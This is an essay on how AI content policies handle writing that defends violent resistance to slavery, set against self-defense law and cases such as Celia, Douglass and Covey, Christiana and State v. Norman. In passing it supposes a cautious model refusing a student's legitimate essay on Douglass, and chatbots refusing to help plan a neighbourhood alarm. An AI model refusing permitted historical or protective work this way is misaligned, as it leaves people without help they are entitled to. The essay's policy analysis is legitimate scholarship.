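The rebels took the *Creole* to Nassau in the Bahamas, where slavery was illegal, and British authorities eventually freed them. American enslavers demanded compensation, and a claims commission set up under an 1853 treaty later awarded it to them and to claimants from two other ships that had carried enslaved people. *Enterprise (slave ship)*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes a February 1855 press report that put the total Britain owed American citizens at $329,000, which also covered other kinds of claims.

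The captives on both ships had tried to escape slavery by force. If the *Creole* rebels had reached New York, an American court following Story's reasoning would probably have treated them as lawfully held, since their papers were genuine and American law recognized the trade. They became free because they reached a place with a different law. The commission then required Britain to pay for their freedom. The comparison is imperfect because different authorities decided the two cases, but the captives' conduct does little to explain why American law favored only one group.

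### Three readings of "unlawful"

Someone reading a policy could judge whether violence was unlawful by the law of the time and place, by the law that binds the user today, or by human rights or natural law.

The best argument for using the law of the time is that "unlawful" normally means against the law in force where and when the act happened. A historian who writes that Celia's act was unlawful in Missouri in 1855 is not approving of the law. Using the law of the time also avoids holding people to rules that did not yet exist.

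But fairness to people in the past matters mainly when someone might punish them, and a content policy only restricts what people can write now. If a policy followed the law of the time, a chatbot could not defend Celia but could defend Mann, because the court had ruled that his shot was no crime. An AI company is unlikely to want that result. Reviewers would also have to settle legal questions that divided judges at the time and choose between American and British law for the *Creole*.

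Present law is easier to apply because companies and users already have to follow it, and Anthropic's ban on illegal uses already refers to it. It also fits a policy meant to prevent harm today. American courts now treat the powers that Ruffin upheld as part of what was wrong with slavery. According to the legal database vLex's page on *State v. Mann*, a later federal decision, *United States v. Diggins*, cites his opinion on how much slavery depended on violence.

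However, a test based on present law allows the student's essay only because American law has changed. Some governments still impose forced labor. If a user living under one of them asked whether workers there may fight their guards, a test based on that user's law would treat the resistance as unlawful, as Missouri treated Celia's. The same essay about the 1850s could also be allowed for a user in one country and refused for a user in another with a narrower law of self-defense.

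Under human rights and natural law, the answer is the same for every user and period. Slavery violates basic rights, so an enslaver's force is unlawful whatever the local statute permits. Judges in slaveholding states knew this idea. In *State v. Reed* (1823), a North Carolina case about killing an enslaved person, Chief Justice Taylor rested the crime on a common law "founded upon the law of nature". The prosecution in *Will*, while arguing for near-absolute power, admitted that absolute slavery was "inconsistent with the moral law". Ruffin made a similar admission in *Mann*.

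The main objection to a natural law test is that people disagree about natural law, and someone planning to attack an official today could claim that it justifies the attack. Ruffin had a related worry that if judges asked which of an enslaver's powers were right, the answer would "probably sweep away all of them", and he did not think judges had the authority to do that. The test would also require AILuminate's annotators to make personal moral judgments, which their instructions tell them to leave out.

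This objection is much weaker for human rights law than for natural law in general. Human rights law specifically prohibits slavery, so an annotator could apply the prohibition without a theory of justice. However, the prohibition only makes the enslaver's force unlawful. How much force the enslaved person may use in return still depends on what is necessary and proportionate.

### The Model Penal Code's definition and the rule on arrests

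Self-defense law requires a threat of unlawful force, so each reading needs a definition of that term. Section 3.11 of the Model Penal Code defines it as force, including confinement, that someone uses without the other person's consent and that is a crime or a civil wrong. Force can still be unlawful if the person using it has a personal excuse, such as duress, but not if he has a legal privilege to use it.

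Under the law of the time, an enslaver had such a privilege, so the person he beat could not claim self-defense. The definition also produces an odd result for Mann. Ruffin did not rule out an owner suing a hirer for permanently reducing an enslaved person's value. If Lydia's wound had done that, Mann's shot could have been a civil wrong against Jones, and the definition does not specify whom the wrong must injure. Lydia might then have had a right to resist Mann, but not Jones if he had fired the same shot.

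Under present law, the definition works well against private enslavers because confinement counts as force. Holding someone in slavery is therefore unlawful force even when nobody is hitting them. The table shows how each reading applies to someone who claims that the resistance was right, assuming the force was necessary and proportionate.

| Resistance | Law of the time | Present American law | Human rights or natural law |
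|---|---|---|---|
| Lydia, had she fought Mann | Endorses a crime | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Will stabs Baxter | Endorses manslaughter | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Celia kills Newsom | Endorses murder | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The *Amistad* revolt | Probably acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| The *Creole* revolt | Endorses a crime under American law | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A fugitive strikes a known federal marshal | Endorses a crime | Unclear | Acceptable, unless the rule on arrests still applies |

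The marshal is the hardest case because the Model Penal Code bars people from forcibly resisting arrest by a known officer, even if the arrest is unlawful. A reader who applies present law could conclude that the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 gave the marshal no valid authority and still find that the fugitive had no right to strike him.

The result depends on how much of the law of the 1850s the reader replaces with present law. No American officer today could lawfully seize a person to return her to slavery, so if the reader applies present law to the whole event, the marshal looks like a kidnapper despite his federal office, and the seizure is hardly an arrest. If the reader changes only the law of self-defense and treats the marshal's office and warrant as valid, the rule on arrests protects him. Deciding to apply present law does not settle which approach is correct.

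Human rights law doesn't automatically solve this problem either. The rule on arrests already covers unlawful arrests, so another reason for calling an arrest unlawful changes nothing. To allow resistance, a reader would have to conclude that the right not to be enslaved overrides the rule. Someone who relied on natural law would probably accept that, but could then find it hard to explain why other people may not resist arrests they consider unjust.

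A narrower reason not to apply the rule to fugitives is that the Act of 1850 removed most of their legal remedy for an unlawful arrest. The usual justification for making people submit to such an arrest is that a court can later release them or award damages, and that fighting an officer is likely to get someone hurt. The Act excluded the alleged fugitive's testimony and stopped courts from interfering with a certified removal. A free Black person whom a commissioner wrongly sent south could face a lifetime of slavery with little chance to correct the mistake.

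Gaston had used similar reasoning in *Will*. He wrote that a person who can expect the law to punish a wrong ought to bear it more patiently, while someone who knows that "human laws afford no redress" is more likely to feel terror and resentment. He also noted that the common law treated some unlawful arrests as provocation. A person who had committed an offense short of felony was guilty of manslaughter, not murder, if he killed an officer in a struggle over an arrest made without a lawful warrant or with unlawful violence.

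That common law rule reduced the crime but did not justify the killing. It would have been more useful to someone an officer seized without a warrant, but marshals in the 1850s usually had warrants that were valid under federal law. Fugitives and allies who fought officers who had warrants risked severe punishment. After the resistance at Christiana, Pennsylvania, in 1851, federal prosecutors brought treason charges.

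## Imminence, necessity and proportion under continuous captivity

Self-defense law fits a single attack with a clear beginning, and Meta's clause on defensive threats also requires an "immediate threat". Slavery seldom fit that pattern. An enslaver could hold a woman captive without constantly striking or threatening her. On many days nobody attacked her, but she still could not leave, because she knew she would be punished if she ran or refused to work, and patrols, courts and neighbors stood ready to enforce that punishment.

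The timing of resistance matters only if the enslaver's force counts as unlawful, as it does under present law or human rights law. Even then, a model or reviewer looking for an immediate threat could accept a blow struck during a whipping as self-defense but reject the same blow an hour after the whipping ended.

### Imminence and immediate necessity

Most American states require both imminence and necessity, according to *Self Defense Without Imminence*. Some, including New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Texas, instead follow the Model Penal Code, which requires force to be "immediately necessary" on the present occasion. The Code's drafters said they deliberately avoided the word "imminent." In their example, an intended victim may disable an assailant who is about to fetch reinforcements if the group would otherwise overwhelm her. Under a strict imminence rule, she would have to wait for the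 group to arrive. A fugitive who saw a lone slave catcher turn back to collect his companions would be in the same position.

Kimberly Ferzan's 2004 law article *Defending Imminence* discusses an example by the criminal law scholar Paul Robinson that comes closer to slavery. A kidnapper locks up a captive and announces that he will kill him in a week. When the kidnapper brings food each morning, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Under a strict imminence requirement, the captive must wait until the kidnapper stands over him with a knife. Robinson argued that the captive may instead act "as early as is required to defend himself effectively".

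The Code's wording helps this captive less than it seems to. Robinson pointed out that killing the kidnapper may not be "immediately necessary" on the first morning, when the captive still has several chances left, so the captive might have to wait for the last one. Waiting gives the kidnapper time to change his mind, but the captive bears the risk that the kidnapper will kill him earlier than planned. If the captive had only one chance, the Code would let him take it.

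The Code's definition of unlawful force includes confinement, so an enslaver uses force on "the present occasion" for as long as he confines an enslaved person. If captivity is the harm she wants to avert, she suffers it every day she waits. Someone applying the Code's test could always tell her to wait for a better moment only if the harm were a future event, such as her death. She would not know when that event would come or which chance to prevent it was her last, since her enslaver might sell her the next day or hold her for forty years.

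Even a strict imminence rule may allow this reading. Steinhoff (2015) defends the imminence requirement in *Self-Defense and Imminence* but observes that many legal codes are satisfied by an attack that is "ongoing or imminent". Alaska's definition of force, which *Self Defense Without Imminence* quotes, includes bodily impact, restraint and confinement, as well as threats of these, but only the threats have to be imminent. In *Ha v. State* (1995), an Alaska court used this definition to deny self-defense to a man who had shot an enemy the morning after the enemy threatened to kill him. The court held that "inevitable" harm is not the same as "imminent" harm. Unlike that man, a captive is already confined, and so does not have to show that confinement is imminent.

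### Locke's state of war

The English philosopher John Locke gave an older reason for treating captivity as a continuing attack. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with that person. Locke reasoned that someone who would take people's freedom by force will probably take everything else once he has them, including their lives. He concluded that people may kill a robber who uses force to get them into his power, even if the robber has not hurt them or said he will.

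Locke described slavery as "the state of war continued". Soldiers at war need not wait for the enemy to raise his weapon before each shot. If an enslaver started a war by seizing someone and has never ended it, his captive likewise may use force whenever she has the opportunity, even while he is eating dinner.

Locke did not draw this conclusion about every enslaved person. His phrase referred to a lawful conqueror and a captive who had forfeited his life by an act that deserved death, and he thought such a captive could rightly be enslaved. He wrote that the captive could bring on his own death by resisting if slavery became unbearable, which is much weaker than a right to resist. But people kidnapped in Africa or born into slavery on a Virginia plantation had not forfeited their lives, so their enslavers resembled Locke's robber rather than his lawful conqueror.

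Locke also thought that a state of war normally ends when the fighting stops, because the injured person can then go to court. He made an exception for courts that openly pervert justice to protect the wrongdoer. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 barred alleged fugitives from testifying at their own hearings, so they did not have the fair court that Locke's rule assumes.

Locke also wrote that the "true remedy of Force without Authority" is to oppose it with force. Liberty Fund (2017) applies this line to the writings of Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had escaped from slavery. According to the essay, the serious question about the resistance Douglass recommended is whether it was wise, not whether it was right. A person could have every right to fight a slave catcher and still make things worse for herself and everyone near her.

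Locke's argument depends on facts that a reviewer can check. Someone must actually hold another person in his power by force, and the victim must have no access to a fair court. These conditions help with the argument's obvious weakness as a guide for content policies, which is that anyone can claim to be at war. A man who shoots a tax official may say that the government has enslaved him, but if he has access to a fair court, he does not meet the conditions.

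### The case for keeping imminence

Ferzan argues that a test based on necessity alone would allow too much killing. She imagines a man who is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is jealous, always armed and quick to shoot, and the man reasonably believes that his friend will kill him on learning of the affair. Under that test, the man may kill his friend today, although the friend suspects nothing and wishes him no harm. Ferzan concludes that self-defense is a right to respond to aggression, and that imminence matters because it shows that the aggression has begun.

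*Self Defense Without Imminence* replies that the man could move to another state or ask for police protection, so killing his friend is not necessary. It accepts that he may kill his friend if every alternative fails. Ferzan's argument is stronger, because the friend has done nothing that would make him a fair target.

But Ferzan's argument does not help an enslaver, who intends to hold his captive, has the means to do it, and has already acted. Ferzan accepts this. She writes that hostage situations, "like slavery", warrant deadly force, and that while a kidnapping continues there is "no need to look to imminence". She thinks Robinson's example persuades people because his captive has already been wronged, and that the captive could kill to escape even if the kidnapper had promised to free him for a ransom. Ferzan only sketches this argument, but she drops the imminence requirement for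 slavery even though she defends it in general.

Ferzan attributes another defense of imminence to George Fletcher, who argued that people may decide for themselves to use force only when an attack leaves the state no time to protect them. She also discusses Joshua Dressler, who adds that human behavior is hard to predict, so someone who acts early may kill a person who would never have attacked.

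These are good reasons to distrust a person who says he had to shoot first, and a content policy has similar reasons to be wary of users who claim that a future threat justifies violence now. But these reasons apply poorly to slavery. The state's marshals hunted fugitives instead of rescuing them, and an enslaved person did not have to predict that her enslaver would hold her captive, because he was already doing so.

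Some judges of the period also gave free men more latitude than a strict imminence rule allows. Ferzan quotes an 1870 Kentucky opinion reasoning that a man in continual danger from a menacing enemy could kill him "whenever and wherever he gives him a chance". By 1882, a Kentucky court had ruled that self-defense does not authorize hunting someone down.

### Douglass and Covey

*Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass* (1845) recounts a fight that fits the ordinary law of self-defense unusually well. Douglass was sixteen, and Thomas Auld, who enslaved him, had rented him to a farmer named Edward Covey. Covey had a reputation for breaking people who resisted, and he beat Douglass repeatedly for about six months. After one severe beating, Douglass walked to Auld's house to ask for protection, and Auld sent him back.

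The fight began a few days later in Covey's stable. In the passage of the *Narrative* reproduced by the education site Exploros, Covey came in with a long rope, caught Douglass by the legs as he climbed down from the loft, and tried to tie him. Douglass sprang away and fell to the floor, then decided to fight and seized Covey by the throat. In a PBS Wisconsin documentary, one speaker describes a two-hour struggle with more wrestling than punching, and another says Douglass wanted to draw a line, not to punish Covey as much as he could.

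Douglass would meet even a strict imminence requirement, since Covey had hold of him. He had already tried a less harmful alternative by going to Auld. He used his bare hands, drew some blood and did Covey no lasting harm, which was a moderate response to a man who was tying him up for a beating. Under present law, he would not need a special rule for enslaved people. Douglass would have been in the wrong under the rule in *State v. Mann*, which gave a hirer an owner's authority over an enslaved person.

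Douglass told the story again in 1855, in *My Bondage and My Freedom*. In this version he had decided beforehand to defend himself if Covey attacked, whereas in 1845 he wrote that he did not know where the spirit to fight came from. The chapter's list of contents, reproduced in Teaching American History's *The Last Flogging*, places "my defensive resolve" before the fight. A person who decides to resist the next attack, and then waits for it, is still defending himself, though a reviewer might take the advance planning as a sign of aggression.

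Douglass also wrote in the 1855 book, in a passage quoted in Harper's Magazine's *Douglass* (2008), that the fight revived "a sense of my own manhood" and that a man without force lacks "the essential dignity of humanity". Self-defense can't support this claim, because it justifies force by the harm prevented rather than by the effect of fighting on the fighter. A student could defend Douglass within a self-defense exception by arguing that Covey was tying him up. If the student instead praised the fight because it made Douglass a man, a cautious model might classify that as endorsing violence for its own sake and refuse, even though Douglass himself made the same argument.

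Ferzan's account of aggression brings these arguments closer together. She writes that an aggressor's act shows a lack of equal respect for the victim. If she is right, Covey attacked Douglass's standing as an equal as well as his body, and Douglass defended both by resisting.

### Killing a sleeping captor

A sleeping enslaver is not about to attack anyone. American courts have faced a similar problem in cases of abused women who killed their sleeping husbands. Judy Norman's husband beat and burned her during some twenty years of marriage, forced her into prostitution and threatened to kill her. As Ferzan recounts, she tried several times to leave, and each time he found her, brought her home and beat her. She shot him while he slept, and a North Carolina jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter.

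In *State v. Norman* (1989), the Supreme Court of North Carolina ruled that a woman who had killed her abusive husband could not claim self-defense. The state's court of appeals had held that the jury should have considered it, but the justices found that the evidence supported neither perfect self-defense, which leads to acquittal, nor the imperfect kind, which reduces the crime. Her husband was asleep, and they thought she had "ample time and opportunity" to find other ways of preventing further abuse. According to Casebriefs' study summary of the case, the court did not want to permit "homicidal self-help".

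According to the same summary, the court defined imminent danger as danger that a person cannot avoid by calling for help or relying on the law. If that were the whole test, an enslaved person would nearly always pass it, because the law was on her enslaver's side. The court assumed that Norman could get help. But Cetient's *State v. Norman* reproduces a psychologist's testimony that Norman believed the law could not protect her, and that nothing in the records contradicted her.

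*While Dangers Gather*, an article on battered women and preemptive war, criticizes courts for judging only the moment of the killing and ignoring the longer history. Judges can also read the Model Penal Code narrowly, although its reference to an "occasion" might seem to let them consider more than that moment. *Self Defense Without Imminence* describes *State v. Schroeder* (1978), in which a Nebraska prisoner shared a locked cell with a man who had threatened to collect a gambling debt by raping him, perhaps that night. The prisoner stabbed his sleeping cellmate. Nebraska's statute follows the Code, but the state supreme court denied him a self-defense instruction because he had faced "nothing more than threats". A dissenting judge answered that the prisoner could not be expected to stay awake every night.

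An enslaved person who killed a sleeping enslaver would have a stronger claim than Norman or the prisoner that nobody was coming to help. But she would have more trouble showing that the killing was defensive, because it might not have averted any harm to her. The enslaver's death could pass her to his heirs, and the state might hang her, as Missouri hanged Celia.

Steinhoff's account of necessity offers a partial answer. He argues that if no available means is likely to provide a complete defense, the defender may use one likely to achieve the best possible result. An enslaved woman who killed a man who raped her every week would at least stop those rapes, even if she remained enslaved. Killing him could also be part of an escape. But if he had already sold her and she was leaving in the morning, killing him that night would look like revenge.

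She would also have to consider milder means, such as slipping out of the house or tying him up. *Model Penal Code section 3.04* allows confinement as protective force if the defender takes reasonable steps to end it once she safely can. A sleeping man is easier to leave or tie up than one who is awake, though he may shout when he wakes.

Philosophers disagree about how much extra risk a defender should accept to spare her attacker. Steinhoff compares a lethal defense that is almost certain to save the victim with a taser that works 99% of the time. He thinks a person facing a culpable attacker may choose the lethal defense. Many readers would find that harsh when the difference in safety is so small. But an enslaved person's options would rarely be so close, since a failed escape could bring a whipping, sale to a distant state, or death.

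Steinhoff reserves this lenient standard for attacks that are ongoing or imminent. Force against other threats may be justified as an emergency measure, but if that force is lethal, the target is permitted to fight back. Unless captivity counts as an ongoing attack, an enslaver who woke as his captive tried to kill him would have a right to defend himself. That conclusion is hard to accept, so people who share Steinhoff's view have a strong reason to treat captivity as an attack.

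### When flight was an alternative

The Model Penal Code requires a person to retreat only if she knows she can do so in complete safety, and few enslaved people could have known that. Baxter shot Will as Will ran, and after 1850 even the free states were dangerous for fugitives. Canada was safer, but someone enslaved in Georgia had to cross most of the country to reach it. Ferzan cites research finding that abused women face a similar danger, since their partners are often most violent when the women try to leave.

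The Code's exceptions would help some enslaved people more than others. Nobody has to retreat from her own dwelling, so a woman attacked in her cabin could stay and fight. Nobody has to retreat from her workplace either, unless she knows that the attacker works there too. A field hand whose overseer attacked her with a knife would therefore have to run if she could do so in complete safety.

The same section requires a person to avoid using deadly force if she can do so with complete safety by giving up a thing to someone who claims a right to it, or by obeying a demand to refrain from something she has no duty to do. An enslaver could have tried to use these rules by demanding his "property" back or ordering a captive not to leave. Neither demand would work under present law, because a person is not a thing and returning to slavery is not completely safe.

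An enslaved mother who could escape alone had a harder decision, because fleeing might protect her but would leave her children with the man she was escaping. Ferzan does not regard a woman as a hostage if only money or social pressure keeps her at home. She cites Stephen Schulhofer's view that the law has to favor escape where it is reasonably possible, even if difficult, because it saves lives. But if defense of others applies, the mother could also use necessary and proportionate force to protect her children.

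The question of flight is simpler for a fugitive cornered by a slave catcher, because she has already run away and he has caught up with her.

### Deadly force against captivity

The Model Penal Code lists kidnapping and forced sex among the threats that permit deadly force, and Hawaii's version (*Use of force in self-protection*, Hawaii State Legislature) adds forcible sodomy. The Code gives no reason for the list, but Locke's argument about the robber suggests one. A kidnapper or rapist takes control of the victim's body, and she cannot know what he will do next or whether he will let her live.

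Ferzan argues that a captor prevents his captive from pursuing her own projects and defining herself, and that this "denial of personhood" is enough to warrant deadly force even without a risk of death. The North Carolina court called Norman's fear of being killed speculative, partly because her husband's earlier violence had not come close to killing her. If captivity itself permits deadly force, she would not have had to prove that he would eventually kill her.

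It is less clear whether the Code's word "kidnapping" covers lifelong slavery. It plainly covers a slave catcher's attempt to carry off a fugitive, if present law governs the seizure. But someone born on a plantation was never taken from anywhere, so a literal reader might say she was not being kidnapped. Ferzan avoids this result by treating kidnapping as an offense that continues until the captive is free. The literal reading would also be perverse, because it would let a person kill to prevent captivity but not to end it after twenty years. An exception for "kidnapping or enslavement" would remove the doubt.

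Proportionality still limits what the captive may do. She may kill her captor if that is the only way to get free, but she may not torture him. Harm to bystanders, a serious problem in revolts, needs a separate justification.

### Slave catchers who thought they were acting lawfully

A marshal's sincere belief in his warrant would not protect him under Thomson's causal account, which treats innocent and guilty attackers alike. Thomson wrote about the right not to be killed, while the marshal threatens the right not to be enslaved. Her reasoning still applies to him if that right is important enough to defend with deadly force.

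The marshal would also be liable under the responsibility account, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan defends, because the marshal chose his office and knew he was sending someone into slavery. But McMahan thinks innocent and culpable attackers should be treated differently, so the fugitive might owe a sincere marshal more restraint than she would owe a kidnapper, though she would not have to let the marshal take her.

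A bystander whom the marshal ordered to join the hunt is more sympathetic, because the law required him to obey. Thomson's account still allows the fugitive to stop him, but on McMahan's, his limited responsibility counts in his favor. Ferzan notes that some philosophers, including Michael Otsuka, would forbid killing wholly innocent threats. But the bystander is not innocent in the way that someone pushed off a cliff onto another person is, because he can stop helping.

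These differences also affect how many people a fugitive may harm. McMahan, as quoted by Ferzan, observes that on the ordinary view, an innocent victim may kill "any number" of culpable aggressors if she has to. A fugitive facing five willing slave catchers would not have to weigh their lives against hers. If some of the five had been forced to take part, the numbers might matter.

McMahan has also argued that a culpable intention can make someone liable before he acts on it. An enslaver who went to bed planning to whip a captive in the morning could therefore be liable while he slept, even if captivity did not count as an ongoing attack.

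Whether the fugitive's force is justified or only excused affects what everyone else at the scene may do. A justified act is permissible, while an excused act is wrong but not blameworthy. Ferzan explains that when someone acts in justified self-defense, other people may help her and the aggressor may not resist. So if a fugitive was justified in raising an axe against a slave catcher, he could not shoot her for it and claim self-defense.

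### Trafficking victims today

The UN's International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021. Some legislatures have created defenses for trafficking victims that don't depend on the timing of an attack.

Wisconsin's defense became important in the case of Chrystul Kizer, a teenager who shot and killed Randall Volar III in 2018 and said he had trafficked her. According to News From The States' *State Supreme Court rules sex trafficking victim can invoke immunity defense*, the authorities were about to arrest him for sex crimes against children. In an appeals court's account, reproduced in Hall Approved's *State v. Chrystul D. Kizer*, she told detectives that she had taken an Uber to his home, shot him because she was upset and "tired of [him] touching her", started a fire and left in his car. A prosecutor could use the journey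 and the fire to argue that she was not responding to an imminent attack.

The Wisconsin statute gives trafficking victims a defense for "any offense committed as a direct result" of the trafficking. According to CSE Institute's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Chrystul Kizer* (2022), the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2022) held that "direct result" requires "a logical, causal connection" between the trafficking and the offense. The court also held that the defense is complete, meaning it can defeat a charge of first-degree intentional homicide rather than only reduce it. Todd Richmond of the Associated Press reported that the vote was four to three.

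The decision did not acquit Kizer. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW clarifies scope of affirmative defense for victims* (2022) notes that the trial court still had to decide whether her jury would hear about the defense. She pleaded guilty to second-degree reckless homicide in 2024, before any jury heard it, and a judge sentenced her to 11 years in prison.

Celia's lawyers had no defense comparable to the Wisconsin defense, which is broader than self-defense. It can cover theft or arson as well as violence, and it depends on what caused the offense, not on whether an attack was imminent.

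A self-defense exception in an AI policy would not necessarily cover a killing that qualified for this defense. A policy that tests whether violence is lawful might cover it, since a victim with a complete defense is not guilty of a crime. But a defense can prevent a conviction without making the act right, so an annotator could still regard the killing as "unlawful violence". If a trafficking victim asked a chatbot whether she could attack her captor while he slept, a chatbot relying on *State v. Norman* would tell her that she had no claim of self-defense, while one relying on Wisconsin's statute would tell her that she might have a complete defense.

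## Collective resistance: from defense of others to revolt

Douglass and Celia each fought one attacker alone, the kind of case self-defense law handles best. Many others resisted slavery together, making plans, keeping guns ready and agreeing to fight whoever came for them. In some revolts, the rebels killed people who threatened nobody.

The rule on defense of others covers the simplest kind of collective resistance, in which a rescuer sees the threat and uses force only against the person making it. Under the Model Penal Code, a rescuer may generally use the force that the person in danger could have used, if the rescuer believes intervention is necessary. A man who sees a slave catcher dragging his friend to a wagon may therefore fight the slave catcher, assuming the seizure counts as unlawful.

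A standing group that protects its members is harder to judge because it prepares when nobody is attacking. It stores guns, arranges an alarm and decides to fight slave catchers without knowing who will come or what they will do. Preparing does not make the later force unlawful. A homeowner may buy a gun months before using it against an armed burglar, and the requirement of immediate necessity applies only when he fires. But an outsider who read the group's plans could easily mistake them for plans to attack.

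An uprising is much harder to fit within self-defense law than the defense of another person. The rebels choose the day and the place, and they may kill people who are asleep or who have never held anyone captive.

### Mutual protection in Lancaster County

Many people escaping slavery passed through Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, which borders Maryland, and some stayed to work. According to a 1911 local history, *The Christiana Riot and The Treason Trials*, outlaws known as the Gap Gang kidnapped Black residents and helped recapture fugitives. In March 1851, a group of men entered a house where John Williams, who had escaped from slavery, was working. They beat him severely and drove away with him in a wagon. They showed no warrant and said only that they were acting for his master.

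According to the same history, residents could not check whether such claims were genuine. This helps the case for people who intervened, because the Model Penal Code judges a defender largely by what he believed. A neighbor who saw strangers carry off a bleeding man without showing papers could reasonably believe he was watching a kidnapping.

Black residents organized to stop these seizures. When three men tried to take a maid from her employer's home, a group led by Ben Whipper rescued her and beat her captors severely, perhaps fatally. William Parker led the best-known group. He was born into slavery around 1822 in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, according to Documenting the American South's *The Freedman's Story*. Parker recalls there that, after he escaped, a stranger came to look at him while he worked in a barnyard, and his employer's son took the man for a slaveholder or kidnapper.

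Parker later admitted to acts that ranged from rescue to revenge. He freed a kidnapped man on the West Chester road after shooting at the captors and being shot in the ankle. Defense of others fits that rescue well because the kidnapping was still in progress. He also tried to kill a man he suspected of betraying someone to slave catchers, but the killing would not have brought the captive back. Another time, he and his companions burned down the house of a Black man who worked as a decoy for kidnappers, and waited with rifles to shoot him if he ran out.

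The attack on the decoy looks more like punishment than defense. The best argument that it was defensive is that he would have lured more people into captivity, but the group could have warned its neighbors about him, and he was not helping to seize anyone when they set the fire. Because the same people carried out the rescue and the arson, an exception for "mutual protection groups" would cover too much unless it also required examining each act.

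Current policies would restrict much of the group's planning, whatever its purpose. Meta removes threats to take up weapons, bring them to a location or enter a location by force. A post promising that armed neighbors would gather at Parker's house could break that rule, and so could a slave catcher's announcement that he would break down the door. A chatbot that followed OpenAI's rule against violent tactics and planning would refuse to plan the arson and might also refuse to help the group arrange an alarm.

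Meta's self-defense clause would not protect an enslaved woman acting alone if she named her enslaver. Parker's group could more easily avoid naming anyone, by threatening "any kidnapper who comes here." But that threat would not meet Meta's requirement of an immediate danger until a kidnapper came.

### The fight at Christiana

Edward Gorsuch enslaved people on his farm of several hundred acres in Baltimore County, Maryland. The uncle who left him the farm had stated in his will that some of them would become free at a set age. In November 1849, four of the men came under suspicion while Gorsuch was investigating a theft of wheat. The four, Noah Buley, Joshua Hammond, Nelson Ford and George Hammond, escaped through a skylight at night. Buley and Joshua Hammond were close to the age of freedom, while Ford and George Hammond had six or seven years left.

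The four settled near Christiana, in Lancaster County, under new names. Peter Woods, a Black resident who took part in the later events, recalled that his neighbors had sworn to keep one another's secrets and that the four men took the same oath. When a stranger asked Woods where he could hire "three or four big colored men" to cut wheat, Woods guessed that the stranger was hunting fugitives and told him little. But in August 1851, an informer wrote to Gorsuch that he had located four men within two miles of each other.

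Gorsuch believed he had been a kind master and could persuade the men to return. He nevertheless obtained warrants from a federal commissioner in Philadelphia under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, then set out with his son Dickinson, several relatives and neighbors, and deputy marshal Henry Kline. A messenger from Philadelphia warned the Black residents. At dawn on September 11, the party reached the stone house that Parker rented. Parker, his wife Eliza and several others were inside, including some of the men Gorsuch wanted.

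Kline explained his authority and read out the warrants, but Parker refused to give anyone up. Eliza Parker blew a horn from an upstairs window to summon help, and her husband said the men outside shot at her. Dozens of neighbors arrived with guns, clubs and farm tools. Two white neighbors, the miller Castner Hanway and the shopkeeper Elijah Lewis, also came. Kline ordered them to help him, as the Act allowed, but they refused. Hanway urged the party to leave. Kline withdrew, but Gorsuch would not go without the men he claimed.

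Witnesses disagreed about who started the fighting that followed. In Parker's two-part account, which The Atlantic Monthly published in 1866, one of the men Gorsuch had enslaved strikes him first, several others beat him until he is helpless, and women then kill him. Dickinson Gorsuch survived severe gunshot wounds. Parker and two companions fled to Canada with Frederick Douglass's help.

### Castner Hanway's trial

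The authorities arrested about forty men, and a grand jury indicted more people for treason than in any other American case up to 1911, according to *The Christiana Riot and The Treason Trials*. The Constitution limits treason to levying war against the United States or aiding its enemies. Prosecutors argued that people who joined together to resist a federal law by force were levying war.

The government tried Hanway first, although he had carried no weapon and struck nobody. His trial began in Philadelphia in November 1851. According to *A History of the Trial of Castner Hanway and Others, for Treason* (1852), by an unnamed member of the Philadelphia bar, the court had a shorthand record made for the judges and lawyers.

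Justice Robert Grier of the U.S. Supreme Court, who presided with a district judge, told the jury that treason by levying war required a conspiracy with a public purpose, such as preventing the enforcement of a law in general. Fugitives who joined together to stop the capture of members of their group had a private purpose, even if they fought or killed an officer. They could be guilty of murder and other felonies, but not of treason. Grier saw no proof of a wider conspiracy and warned against stretching the crime to cover doubtful cases.

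The jury acquitted Hanway in about fifteen minutes. Prosecutors dropped the other treason cases, and no court convicted anyone of killing Gorsuch. But the verdict did not establish a right to resist. Grier had no doubt that Gorsuch's killers were murderers, and also blamed abolitionist speakers for the death.

Grier's distinction between private and public purposes roughly separates mutual protection from an uprising. It is useful for deciding who levied war, but it is little help in judging who acted rightly, since freeing everyone in a county is no worse an aim than protecting four men from capture. Parker's group was also close to the boundary between private and public purposes, because it intended to resist every slave catcher who came and in that sense opposed the whole law.

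### Whether Christiana fits defense of others

Most of what Parker's side did fits defense of others if we use present law or human rights law to decide what is unlawful. Gorsuch had come to return people to slavery, a harm serious enough to permit deadly force. The threat was immediate because he was at the house with armed men. Parker was in his own home, so he had no duty to retreat. The group had planned its alarm, but it fought only after Gorsuch's party arrived.

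A captor's promise to release someone later does not give him a right to hold the person now, so Gorsuch could not have justified holding the four men by saying that he planned to free two of them soon. The two younger men faced years more in slavery, and all four would have been back under the control of someone they had angered.

The presence of Kline, the deputy marshal, weakens the case somewhat, because Parker had no right to fight him if the Model Penal Code's rule on arrests applied. But Kline had withdrawn by the time the resisters killed Gorsuch, who was a private claimant, not an officer. A prosecutor could reply that Gorsuch was helping to carry out a federal warrant, though a reader applying present law might consider that warrant invalid.

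Necessity is harder to show. The resisters outnumbered Gorsuch's party by the end, so they might have been able to disarm him and send him home. But he was armed, he refused to leave, and he could have come back with more men, like the assailant in the Model Penal Code drafters' example.

The final blows are the hardest part to justify as defense of others. If Gorsuch was already helpless, as Parker wrote, nobody needed to kill him to protect the fugitives, so defense of others would cover the resistance but not the killing. A student could still write a sound defense of Parker's stand, as long as the essay did not assume that a right to resist justified everything the resisters did.

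### Nat Turner's revolt

The enslaved preacher Nat Turner and a few other men began a revolt in Southampton County, Virginia, on the night of August 21, 1831. They went from farm to farm, killing white people, taking guns and horses, and gathering recruits until they numbered about sixty. They killed at least 55 people within two days, many of them women and children. After militia defeated the rebels, white soldiers and mobs killed many Black people who had taken no part in the revolt. Virginia hanged Turner in November.

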